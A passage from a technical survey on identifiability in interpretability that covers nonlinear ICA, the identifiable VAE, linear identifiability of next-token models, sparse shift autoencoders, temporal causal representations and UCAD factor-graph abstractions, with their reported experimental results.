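The more widely used solution leaves f free and adds an observed variable u that changes the distribution of the sources. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, allow u to be the time, a class label, the recent past, or text that accompanies an image. The sources must be independent of one another once u is known:

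log p(s | u) = Σ q_i(s_i, u)

Adding a second context to the example, in which x only ranges from 0 to 0.5, shows why this helps. The inputs x and y are still independent, but the rank, computed with the formula from the first context, now depends on S1. When S1 is 0.4, the rank can take any value from 0 to 1, but when S1 is 1.2, it cannot exceed 0.375. The second context therefore rules out S1 and the rank as a solution, because they are independent only in the first context, while x and y are independent in both. Each new context rules out more false solutions in this way.

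Hyvärinen and colleagues turn this into a training method. They pair each measurement with its true u, make a second dataset by shuffling the values of u, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. The network must compute n features from x, then score each feature against u separately and add the scores. They prove that with unlimited data, these features are the sources, up to order and an invertible function of each. The main condition, which they call the assumption of variability, is that u affects the sources strongly and in diverse enough ways. For n sources, it requires 2n + 1 values of u whose effects are linearly independent.

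The extra information has to come from outside the network. It could be the language of the text or the dataset the text came from. A network's own layers each offer another view of the same input, but later layers are deterministic functions of earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, which studies recovery from two views, points out that this kind of training fails if one view determines the other, because each view needs some variation of its own.

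### The identifiable variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to generate data from latent variables. Its decoder turns latent values z into data x, and its encoder estimates z from x. An ordinary VAE gives z a fixed distribution, so the impossibility results apply. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, made the model identifiable by letting the distribution of z depend on u:

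p(z | u) = Π_i [Q_i(z_i) / Z_i(u)] · exp( Σ_j T_ij(z_i) · λ_ij(u) )

Each latent variable has k statistics T_ij, and the context sets their weights λ_ij. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, the statistics are z_i and z_i², so k = 2. Q_i does not depend on the context, and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their theorem assumes that x = f(z) + noise, where different latent values always give different f(z). It also requires mild conditions on the noise and the statistics, and n·k + 1 contexts for which the matrix

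L = (λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u_nk) − λ(u₀))

is invertible. If two models then fit the data perfectly, their parameters satisfy

T(f⁻¹(x)) = A · T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + c

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c. The tilde marks the second model. In words, both models recover the same statistics of the latent variables, up to one linear map and a shift. All the models related in this way form an equivalence class. Under further conditions, A can only reorder the variables and transform each one separately, so each recovered variable corresponds to exactly one true variable.

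Two Gaussian variables with a mean of zero illustrate how the contexts must differ. If only the variances change, k = 1 and the theorem requires three contexts. Variances of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) are enough, because each variable changes once without the other. With variances of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4), the data form a round cloud in every context, so any rotation fits and the variables can't be identified. If the means change too, the theorem requires five contexts, and for 100 such variables it requires 201. Gaussians whose means change while their variances stay fixed are a second exception, because adjusting the means can hide a rotation however many contexts there are.

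Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on five simulated sources in 40 contexts. It reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources.

A language model's activations meet the theorem's assumptions less well. The theorem allows no more latent variables than measured dimensions, which superposition would violate. Features also remain dependent within a context, since knowing that a text is in French does not make its topic independent of its tone. Text is also discrete, and although the published paper extended the theorem to discrete observations, Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible in the discrete case.

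The number of contexts may be less of an obstacle. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only a few concepts, each represented by a direction in the latent space, and leave the rest of the space undetermined. Their contexts are an unfiltered dataset and datasets filtered by one or more concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. Typically, n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts, so 5 concepts in a 1,000-dimensional latent space would need 7 datasets instead of about 1,000.

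In simulations with up to eight latent dimensions, the method recovered the concepts with an MCC between 0.86 and 0.98. It does not require information about which concepts each dataset was filtered by, but somebody has to provide datasets that differ in the right ways, because it will not find a concept that is equally common in all of them.

### What two models with the same predictions share

Language models are trained to predict the next token, not to separate latent variables. But if that training allows only one representation, researchers could still expect to find the same variables in every model trained on the same text. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) works out how much two models must share if they give every next token the same probability after every text.

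They write a language model as

p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x)ᵀ g(y) )

where f(x) is the model's final representation of the text x, and g(y) is a vector for the possible next token y. Comparing y with a fixed reference token y₀ gives

log [ p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ] = f(x)ᵀ ( g(y) − g(y₀) )

If two models make the same predictions, the left-hand side is the same for both. Suppose both representations have d dimensions, and choose d tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in linearly independent directions. Putting these vectors side by side in a matrix G, and those of the second model in G̃, gives Gᵀf(x) = G̃ᵀf̃(x). We can solve this for f:

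f(x) = M · f̃(x), with M = (Gᵀ)⁻¹ G̃ᵀ

The same matrix M works for every text. This argument relies on the diversity condition, under which both the difference vectors and the representations of all texts span the whole space. A model with 768 dimensions needs only 769 suitable tokens, including the reference, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that fail this condition or whose representations have different numbers of dimensions. The linear relation then holds only within the parts of the two representations that affect the predictions. Outside these parts, the representations can differ in any way.

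Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties models with the same predictions must share. For example, take any text and append the question "Is the text written in English?" A model represents this question linearly if its representation of the text with the question, as far as it matters for the answer, equals a fixed matrix times its representation of the text alone, plus a fixed vector. They prove that this holds in all such models or in none, provided that it involves only the parts of the representations that affect the predictions. Where it holds, a linear probe can read the answer from the original text's representation.

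Another well-known regularity is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". The theorem preserves this parallelism only within the part of the space that matters for prediction, but researchers see it in the full vectors of many models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training procedure favors some solutions over others.

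The theorem leaves two gaps for someone looking for a high-level causal model. First, M can be any invertible matrix, so equal predictions do not determine the axes. A variable that lies along one coordinate in one model may be spread across hundreds in another. Second, the theorem does not cover the layers that produce the final representation f. Two models that compute x + y + z can have the same final representation even if one starts by adding x and y and the other starts by adding y and z, so f does not show whether a model computed x + y along the way.

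Real models also never make exactly the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues note that models of this form give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, but many sequences never occur in real text. No such model can match the true distribution exactly, so even two well-trained models may deviate from it in different ways.

### Recovering the concepts behind a text

Marconato and colleagues make no assumptions about how people produce text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next token. The concepts are discrete and may influence one another in any way. Under these assumptions, the final representation is approximately

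f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = c_i | x)]_i + b

Here c is a combination of values for all the concepts. The bracket contains one entry for each possible combination, namely the logarithm of its probability given the text. Next-token training would therefore produce a linear function of what the text reveals about its concepts. The theorem requires the following:

- Diversity: as in *All or None*, enough tokens have linearly independent difference vectors.
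- Approximate invertibility: the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts. If ε is the remaining probability of all the other combinations, ε must be close to zero.
- Similar tokens: learning only which of the chosen tokens occurred barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. The permitted change shrinks as ε does.
- Coverage: given the text, switching from one of these tokens to another changes the log-probability of every combination by only a small amount.

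When ε is zero, the formula is exact and the last two conditions are unnecessary. Otherwise, the requirement that tokens be similar is the hardest to assess. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that each token typically depends on only a few concepts. But by Bayes' rule, if two tokens implied the same probabilities for the concepts, their relative frequency would be the same under every concept, and knowing the concepts would not help predict which of the two comes next. The tokens therefore have to differ enough to carry information about the concepts while still being similar enough to satisfy the theorem.

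The formula also does not let us read off the concepts one by one. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, while a representation has at most thousands of dimensions. The matrix A must therefore compress the list, so in general we cannot reconstruct all the probabilities from f(x). Liu and colleagues show that a linear classifier can still detect a single concept from pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. They leave unmixing all the concepts to future work.

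The first test of the theory used simulated data with randomly generated causal graphs over the concepts. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables increased. The theorem predicts this, because more observed variables make the concepts easier to infer.

The experiments on real language models used 27 sets of contrasting examples, one for each yes-or-no concept. Each set provided the direction in which its concept changes the representation and the training data for a linear classifier of that concept. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier aligned with its own concept's direction and only weakly with the others. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. Each classifier should match its concept's direction because both came from the same examples, and unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway in a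 space with so many dimensions.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether SAE features correlate with the concept probabilities that these classifiers estimate. They trained four SAE designs on Pythia models of three sizes and found the best-matching feature for each concept. The average correlations stayed below 0.8, which suggests that sparsity alone doesn't fully separate the concepts.

### Variables of the text and variables of the computation

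These theorems recover variables that helped to generate the data, whereas a high-level causal model of a network needs the variables that the network computes with. The two coincide if the network works out a data variable and later layers use it to make the prediction. For example, the grammatical number of a writer's subject determines the form of the verb, and in the subject-verb experiments described earlier, the language model stored that number and used it to choose the verb.

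They can differ when a network takes a shortcut. Suppose every product review in a dataset begins with a star rating, and a network has to predict whether the reviewer would buy the product again. The reviewer's opinion produced both the stars and the wording. One network infers the opinion from the wording, and another uses only the stars. If the stars and the wording always agree, both networks make the same predictions on these reviews. If the diversity condition also holds, the derivation above implies that their final representations are linearly related on these reviews, so a probe for opinion works equally well on both. But only the first network has an internal variable for what the wording expresses, and the second would misclassify a sarcastic five-star review.

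Khemakhem and colleagues produced a shortcut of this kind in an experiment with time-contrastive learning, an earlier method that trains a network to recognize which segment of a time series a measurement comes from. In theory, the network has to learn the sources if it fits perfectly with unlimited data, but high accuracy alone does not guarantee this. They constructed data in which the average of one measured variable differed so much between segments that this variable was enough to identify the segment. The network classified the segments accurately without unmixing the data, and its features did not match the sources. The identifiable VAE still recovered the sources because it has to model the whole distribution of the measurements.

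A network can also contain a data variable without using it. People use a carry when they write out sums, and Llama 3.1 8B has a carry signal in its activations, but the model seems not to use it. Conversely, a network can compute with variables that played no part in producing the text. The induction circuit from the first section relies on a copy of the preceding token stored at each position, but that copy is not a hidden cause of what people write.

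Interventions can distinguish these cases if they swap activations in earlier layers, using reviews whose stars and wording disagree. If the prediction follows the stars whatever the wording, the network computes with the rating, even though a probe on ordinary reviews would have found the reviewer's opinion. Swapping the final representations of two reviews would not distinguish the cases, because the prediction depends only on the final representation and so changes in both review networks.

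## Causal representation learning and the variation it needs

Nonlinear ICA still requires hidden variables to be independent within each context, and the variables of an algorithm usually aren't. Causal representation learning drops this assumption. It allows hidden variables to cause one another and aims to recover both the variables and the graph that connects them. It relies on changes in the data to do this, so it can only separate variables that sometimes change separately.

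### Arrows that disappear into the mixing

The field starts from the model

x = g(c)

where c is a vector of latent variables with a causal graph of their own, x is what the researcher measures, and g is an unknown mixing function. In applications to language models, x is usually a text, and the researcher works with the activations that the network computes from it.

Even if the activations are a linear mixture of the latents, ordinary data cannot determine the graph. Suppose c1 is random and c2 = c1 + e, where e is independent of c1. Any linear mixture of c1 and c2 is then also a linear mixture of c1 and e, so a model with the arrow c1 → c2 and a model with two independent variables both fit the data perfectly. ICA would return the second. Any linear causal graph over the latents can be replaced in this way by independent variables and a different mixing.

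An intervention can distinguish the two models. Setting c2 to random values unrelated to c1 removes the arrow in the first model and makes the two variables independent. In the second model, the same intervention would have to create a new dependence, because e = c2 − c1 now depends on c1. If we assume that an intervention cuts its target off from its causes and adds no new ones, only the first model, which has the arrow, remains.

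### Four kinds of evidence

The main theorems differ in the evidence they need and in what they recover.

| Source of evidence | Data required | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on the latents | Datasets from interventions that together reach every latent | At best, the latents up to order and scale, and their graph |
| Several environments | An unfiltered dataset and at least n + 1 datasets filtered by different combinations of n concepts | The n concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift, but no graph |
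| Paired samples | Pairs that differ in some of the varying concepts but not always the same ones | Changes in those concepts up to order and scale, but no graph |
| Temporal order | Sequences in which the past affects the latents in enough different ways, and a sparse graph | The latents up to order and a separate transformation of each, and their graph |

In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues describe the first row as the typical case, where learning both the latents and their graph usually takes data from many interventions on the latents. The exact guarantee depends on the kind of intervention and on the mixing function. The number of datasets needed generally grows with the number of latents, which is a serious problem for a language model with thousands of latents.

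### Recovering only a few concepts

The method of Rajendran and colleagues from the previous section avoids this cost because it recovers only a few concepts. The value of a concept for a given text or picture is the projection of the latent vector z onto the concept's direction a, written ⟨a, z⟩. A dataset filtered for the value b contains mostly examples whose projection is close to b:

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · exp( −(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ² )

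Here p is the unfiltered distribution, which can have almost any form, so the concepts may depend on one another.

Recovering a single concept, such as redness, requires one unfiltered dataset and two datasets filtered with different target values, b and b′. The log-ratio of how common an example is in the first filtered dataset and in the unfiltered one reveals (⟨a, z⟩ − b)², which is how far the example's redness is from b but not in which direction. The difference between the log-ratios for the two filtered datasets is a constant plus (b − b′)·⟨a, z⟩/σ², so it gives the redness itself up to scale and shift. The mixing function can be highly nonlinear because it cancels out of these ratios.

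When there are several concepts, the theorem also requires that for any two, some dataset is filtered by the first and not by the second. For example, if every collection of red objects contained only small ones, we could not distinguish redness from size.

This approach yields no causal graph, and its latent space need not match the process that generated the data. Filtering the data is also not an intervention, because selecting red objects also raises the proportion of strawberries.

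The paper's experiment on a language model tests a consequence of this view of concepts, not the recovery theorem. Rajendran and colleagues assumed that LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, already represents truth linearly. An existing method averages the differences between activations for true and false answers, then adds that average to the model's activations. If the answers are varied enough, differences unrelated to truth should average out. Rajendran and colleagues changed the average to give more weight to examples similar to the current question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 28.8% with the plain average and to 29.5% with the weighted one. The weighted version also disturbed the model's other predictions more. Both versions need labeled true and false answers, so neither discovers the concept.

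### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs less supervision. It uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in attractiveness, color and texture, but not in shape or object.

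1. The language model processes both texts, and the researcher records the final layer's activations at the last token of each.
2. The researcher subtracts one activation vector from the other. If activations are a linear function of the concepts, everything the two texts share cancels out, and the difference δ depends only on the concepts that changed.
3. A linear encoder r and decoder q learn to reconstruct δ from a few features:

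   minimize E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

The symbol ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero features, so β limits how many are active on average. In practice, training limits the sum of their absolute values instead. Each column of the decoder gives the direction for one concept.

An ordinary SAE has to account for every concept in a text, possibly far more than there are dimensions. A sparse shift autoencoder only has to account for the concepts that vary within pairs. The theorem makes five assumptions about them:

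- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The varying concepts have linearly independent directions, so there are no more of them than dimensions.
- The changes in the data span all of these directions.
- For each varying concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include, between them, changes in all the others.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The first three assumptions determine the concepts up to an invertible linear map, which could still mix all of them. Only the concepts' order and scale remain unknown if the other two assumptions also hold and β equals the true average number of changes.

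Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic and a third in both. On average, (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 of the correct features are active. Replacing the sentiment feature with the sum of sentiment and topic means that pairs that differ only in topic activate both features. This raises the average to (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.67, which exceeds the limit. The proof shows that under these assumptions any remixing raises the average.

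If sentiment and topic always change together, both versions have two active features on every pair, so sparsity can't distinguish them. The method then finds a plane that contains both concepts, but it doesn't find the right axes within that plane. If sentiment and topic also change in a fixed proportion, all the differences lie along one line, and the method returns a single variable that blends them.

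The assumption of continuous change also matters. Suppose every change has the same size and direction, and the first feature is sentiment minus topic. This feature is zero when both concepts change, so the wrong answer averages (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33 active features, the same as the right one. According to an appendix to the paper, distributions with finitely many possible changes fail the assumption. Several of the paper's language tests still use yes-or-no contrasts, such as masculine to feminine or English to French, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their results.

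On simulated data with up to ten concepts, the method had an MCC of at least 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 for a baseline autoencoder. The next table shows the MCC on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The linear probe is a classifier trained on the concept labels.

| What varies within the pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English or French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
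| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English–French or English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is largest in the third row, where the two concepts are correlated and the theory predicts that the method should help most. But it nearly disappears on the smaller Pythia 70M, where the method scores 0.71 against 0.70 for a public SAE. In the first row and the truthfulness test, only one concept varies, so there is no second concept to separate it from.

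The theorem also assumes that the number of varying concepts is known. When Joshi and colleagues gave the encoder more features than varying concepts, the MCC on four simple datasets fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but the learned directions became better at predicting how activations change when a single concept changes. As they acknowledge, a higher MCC therefore does not always mean better steering.

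Most of the steering tests compare vectors and don't involve the model's output. In one exception, the researchers took the feature that correlated best with gender labels and added its direction to Gemma's final layer while the model continued prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". The continuations shifted to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with the public SAE's direction. This intervention shows that the direction influences pronouns, but the final layer feeds directly into the prediction, so the result does not show that earlier layers compute with a gender variable. The paper reports no interchange interventions.

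### Tokens as a time series

None of the pairs reveals which concept causes which. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, try to recover the arrows as well by treating the activations at successive tokens as a time series:

x_t = A·z_t

z_t = Σ_τ B_τ·z_(t−τ) + M·z_t + ε_t

Here x_t is one layer's activation at token t, and z_t contains the latent features. The matrix B_τ describes how features affect others τ tokens later, M describes effects within the same token, and ε_t is independent noise. The effects in M cannot form a cycle. Training fits a linear autoencoder together with these matrices and penalizes large noise terms and nonzero entries in B and M.

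The guarantee has four conditions:

1. The latents have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere.
2. Earlier latents affect later ones in enough different ways, much like the variability condition of nonlinear ICA.
3. The graph is sparse. Link each variable to its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. No variable may then have a neighbor that is linked to all its other neighbors.
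4. Any two variables linked within a token have different causes at earlier tokens.

If the first three hold and the learned model has as few links as possible, it recovers the latents up to order and scale. If the fourth also holds, the causal graph is identifiable too. Song and colleagues derive this from an earlier theorem for nonlinear models, which leaves a separate transformation of each latent undetermined. In the linear model, that transformation can only be a change of scale.

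Sparsity is essential here because the mixing can again absorb arrows within a token. The first experiment used three latents with four delayed arrows and two within the same token. A calculation from the published matrices shows that a model with no same-token arrows predicts each step as well as the true model but needs seven delayed arrows. The true model has six arrows in total, only one fewer, yet the method recovered both matrices almost exactly.

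This success does not quite test the theorem, however, because the simulated noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose sharp peak at zero violates the smoothness condition. Song and colleagues chose this distribution to avoid the rotation problem of Gaussian variables, so the recovery probably depends on non-Gaussian noise, as in linear ICA.

The linear model's main practical advantage is scale. It maintained an MCC of about 0.9 on simulated data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, whereas one earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another could not handle more than 16. The MCC measures how well the method recovered the latents, but not how well it recovered the arrows between them.

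The researchers also trained the model on real activations from Pythia 160M, using 50 million tokens, 3,072 features and delays of up to 20 tokens. It found delayed links from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal texts and from nationalities, such as "Japanese", to the nouns that often follow them. Within a token, it linked a feature for months to one for full dates, though with a coefficient of only 0.02. It performed about as well as ordinary SAEs on standard SAE benchmarks. Song and colleagues note that the clearest relations follow explicit syntax, as in legal formulas and computer code.

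They also tested whether the model could find a relation known to be in the text. Their score was the coefficient of the expected arrow divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For legal texts the model scored 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. The scores were 8.63 and 0.94 for XML files, and 2.66 and 0.74 for emails. The comparison is probably biased toward the new method, because its penalty pushes most coefficients toward zero, which also shrinks the standard deviation.

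None of these experiments changed an activation inside Pythia. The test described as steering measured whether word pairs such as "king" and "queen" produce similar changes in the features, and the average correlations were above 0.86. As with the Causal Concept Graphs described earlier, an intervention on the arrows would fail because features in the same layer cannot affect one another, even at different tokens. The arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" may accurately describe how judges write, but in a high-level model of the network it would have to connect features in different layers.

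### Variation as the limit

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues conclude from theorems of this kind that what can be identified depends on the variation an investigator can observe or produce. They give the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, showing that a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. New kinds of interaction might also reveal variables that people don't have a word for yet.

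How much this matters depends on the purpose. According to the position paper, a yes-or-no classifier needs the concepts only up to an invertible linear map. Steering may need only the subspace that contains a group of related concepts, but editing a model's knowledge requires the individual variables. A high-level causal model also requires them, because each variable has its own mechanism and arrows.

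Neel Nanda and colleagues argue, more pragmatically, that researchers should choose measurable tasks related to their final goal and judge methods by their success on them. If a steering vector makes a model refuse harmful requests, proving that the vector is unique may seem unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues accept that such success may be enough for exploration. But they argue that it supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the same task but fail at the final goal, which they see as a question of identifiability. They cite probes on SAE features that failed on new kinds of data and knowledge edits that stopped working when the question was paraphrased.

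The reply is convincing about what success on one task can show. But a theorem also guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail, and the larger sparse shift autoencoders predicted the effects of concept changes better even though they were further from the identifiable solution. The theory is useful in practice because researchers can check its assumptions, for example by looking for pairs in the data in which sentiment changes and topic does not.

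### Which conditions hold in a trained network

Linearity is the best supported of these conditions, especially in the final layer, where the results on next-token training apply. It still has exceptions. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

The limit on the number of concepts is harder to meet. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can pair texts at random, but two random texts can differ in almost any concept, so the varying concepts may again outnumber the dimensions. Carefully edited pairs keep the number small, but somebody has to decide what to edit, and the method can only find concepts that the edits change.

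The smooth, independent noise in the temporal model is at best an approximation. The tokens so far determine every activation, so the only new randomness at each step is the choice of one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. That choice cannot supply thousands of independent continuous noise terms.

Researchers can check whether two concepts vary separately only if they have thought of both. Repeating the training does not help, because every run will blend concepts that always change in the same proportion. A concept that never varies in the data, such as a rare trigger, will not appear at all.

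Anyone with access to a network can easily overwrite its activations, but this doesn't meet the theorems' requirement for interventions on the latents, because overwriting a neuron usually changes several latents at once. In the two-neuron "and" network, the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. Setting h1 to zero and rotating back changes the inputs from (1, 1) to (0.44, 1.20). To change only the first input, a researcher would have to move the activations along that input's direction, which the method was supposed to find.

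Researchers can instead intervene earlier in the computation. Editing the input text keeps the activations within their normal range, but replacing "king" with "queen" may change more than gender. Researchers can also switch off one attention head at a time and treat the later-layer activations that result from each as a separate environment. This could produce thousands of datasets without anyone having to name a concept. But they would still need evidence that each change affects only a few latents, and a single head may contribute to many.

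## Learning the whole high-level model from activations

Saulus and colleagues try to learn every part of a high-level model at once: its variables, the arrows between them, their mechanisms and the neurons that carry each variable. Their method, Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery (UCAD), needs only recorded activations and the number of variables to look for. It assumes that neurons influence one another through a few shared quantities. On artificial systems built to fit this assumption, it recovered the hidden variables fairly well. On a small trained network, it clearly found only one of the variables the researchers expected.

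### Factors between neurons

UCAD builds on factor graphs, a type of causal graph that Lopez and colleagues introduced in 2022. In a factor graph, arrows run from neurons to factors and from factors to other neurons, but never directly between neurons. If 100 neurons each influence the same 100 others, an ordinary graph needs 10,000 arrows. If all of this influence passes through one factor, a factor graph needs only 200.

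The graph over neurons is a table A, with A_ij = 1 if neuron i influences neuron j. A second table, Q, records which neurons feed each factor, and a third, R, records which neurons each factor drives. They fit together as a Boolean product:

A_ij = 1 exactly when some factor k has Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1

The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors needed to reproduce it. Low-rank causal discovery assumes that this rank is much smaller than the number of neurons.

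For example, suppose X1 and X2 feed factor Z1, while X2 and X3 feed Z2. Z1 drives X4 and X5, and Z2 drives X5 and X6. The neurons then influence one another as follows:

| | X4 | X5 | X6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone with only this table can work out the factors by looking for anchors. The term comes from topic modeling, where an anchor is a word that occurs in only one topic. Here, an in-anchor is a neuron that feeds only one factor, and an out-anchor is a neuron that only one factor drives.

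X1 acts only through Z1, so its row lists exactly the neurons that Z1 drives. X2 acts through both factors, so its row combines the rows of X1 and X3. The in-anchors are therefore the neurons with minimal rows, meaning rows that don't strictly contain another neuron's row. Here they are X1 and X3. Similarly, the out-anchors are the neurons with minimal columns, X4 and X6.

The two minimal rows differ, so there are two factors. X1's row shows that one factor drives X4 and X5. X4's column shows that X1 and X2 influence the factor that drives X4. This is the same factor, because X1 influences X4 but not X6. Repeating these steps with X3 and X6 recovers the rest of the factor graph.

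If we remove X1 and X3, only the row for X2 remains, and X2 influences X4, X5 and X6. A single factor then explains the whole table, so Z1 and Z2 merge. Adding a hundred neurons that feed both factors would not separate them again, because these neurons would all have the same row as X2.

Without anchors, several high-level models can also be equally small. Suppose three neurons A1, A2 and A3 each influence two of the neurons B1, B2 and B3, skipping the one with their own number. We could give each upstream neuron its own factor, so that the first factor takes input from A1 and influences B2 and B3. Or we could give each downstream neuron its own factor, so that the first takes input from A2 and A3 and influences B1. Both models use three factors and imply the same six influences, but their high-level variables are different.

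### What the theorems guarantee

To get a high-level model from a factor graph, we leave out the neurons and connect the factors directly. In the first example, suppose X4 and X6 also feed a third factor, Z3. Then Z1 influences Z3 through X4, and Z2 influences it through X6, so the high-level graph is Z1 → Z3 ← Z2.

Saulus and colleagues prove that this high-level model is a causal abstraction of the neuron-level model for any input distribution. If a researcher sets X4 to a constant, the matching high-level intervention changes the mechanism of Z3 by replacing a value that depended on Z1 with that constant. The proof requires that factors have no noise of their own.

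The theorem covers interventions on neurons, but a researcher might also want to intervene on the high-level variables. Setting X1 and X2 could fix Z1 at a chosen value, but it would also disturb Z2, which depends on X2. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, show that in linear models, every hard intervention on the high-level variables is possible only if each variable has its own neurons, with no overlap. Overlapping factors are probably more realistic, but they are harder to control separately.

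A second theorem shows that if every factor has an in-anchor and an out-anchor, the graph over neurons determines the factor graph up to the order of the factors. This holds even if the researcher doesn't know which neurons are the anchors. Inferring the graph over neurons from data also requires assuming the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and at least two neurons feeding each factor. The last assumption helps because X1 and X2 both point to X4, which makes X4 a collider and reveals the direction of the arrows.

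Anchors determine which neurons belong to each factor, but not the factor's value. If we replace Z1 with its cube and apply a cube root before it drives any neurons, the activations stay the same. This ambiguity mostly disappears if each factor is a weighted sum of its neurons. For example, if Z1 = 2·X1 + X2, then X4 stays the same whenever X1 rises by 1 and X2 falls by 2, and only a factor that weights X1 and X2 in a 2:1 ratio can reproduce this. Only the factor's scale and a constant shift remain unknown. The same holds if the neurons are linear functions of the factors that drive them.

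### Fitting the factors to data

UCAD looks for the factor graph and the mechanisms that best predict the activations:

1. For every neuron and factor, the program draws one of three options: the neuron feeds the factor, the factor drives the neuron, or there is no arrow between them.
2. It computes each factor from the neurons that feed it, and then predicts each neuron from the factors that drive it.
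3. It scores the predictions by their log-likelihood, treating the errors as Gaussian noise and skipping any neuron that the researcher overwrote.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the mechanisms and the probabilities of the three options to raise the score.

The solution's graph must have no cycles. In a layered network, all the neurons that feed a factor must also lie in earlier layers than all the neurons it drives. Every factor must have an anchor on each side, and the model may use only about 20% of the possible arrows.

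The anchor constraint needs a quantity that changes smoothly. For factor k, the program computes

c_k = Σ_i Q_ik · Π_(l≠k) (1 − Q_il)

During training, the entries of Q lie between 0 and 1. A neuron adds nearly 1 to the sum only if it feeds factor k and almost certainly no other. The program requires c_k to be at least 0.99, and it sets the same requirement for the out-anchors using R.

Saulus and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned model can be from a true abstraction. A researcher can intervene on the neurons and then compute the factors, or make the matching intervention in the high-level model. The bound limits the average difference between the two results, and it falls as the score improves, provided that the mechanisms don't change too abruptly. A low bound would show that the learned factors are consistent with the network, but not that they are the only consistent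 ones.

### Results on artificial systems

The researchers first tested UCAD on random factor graphs with anchors and a known number of factors. For each graph, they trained 60 to 80 models with different settings and random seeds. Among the models that met the constraints, they kept the one that best predicted held-out data. This selection is fair because it doesn't use the true factors. The table shows the MCC for some of the systems, averaged over five graphs each.

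| System | 16 neurons, 3 factors | 64 neurons, 6 factors |
|---|---|---|
| All mechanisms linear, layered | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Factors nonlinear in their neurons, layered | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| The same without layers | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| The same without layers, with noise | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| All mechanisms nonlinear, no layers, with noise | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Across the 13 settings in which at least one kind of mechanism was linear, the average MCC was 0.83. As a baseline, randomly rotating the learned factors in several of these settings lowered the MCC to between 0.58 and 0.65. UCAD therefore found the factors' axes as well as the space that contains them, although the axes were often imperfect. In the linear systems with 16 neurons, combinations of the learned factors predicted the true ones perfectly, but the MCC was only 0.87 or 0.88 because some learned factors mixed two true ones.

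When all the mechanisms are nonlinear, the theory allows any invertible change to each factor, so a lower MCC is not surprising. A version of the score that also detects nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 for 16 neurons and 0.79 for 64. Other measures that should tolerate such changes gave lower scores, and Saulus and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

Training on interventions made little difference. On linear systems with 64 neurons and no layers, models trained only on ordinary data scored 0.83, while models also trained on interventions scored 0.81. This is encouraging for larger systems, where intervening on every neuron would take a lot of computation.

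### Divisibility by 6

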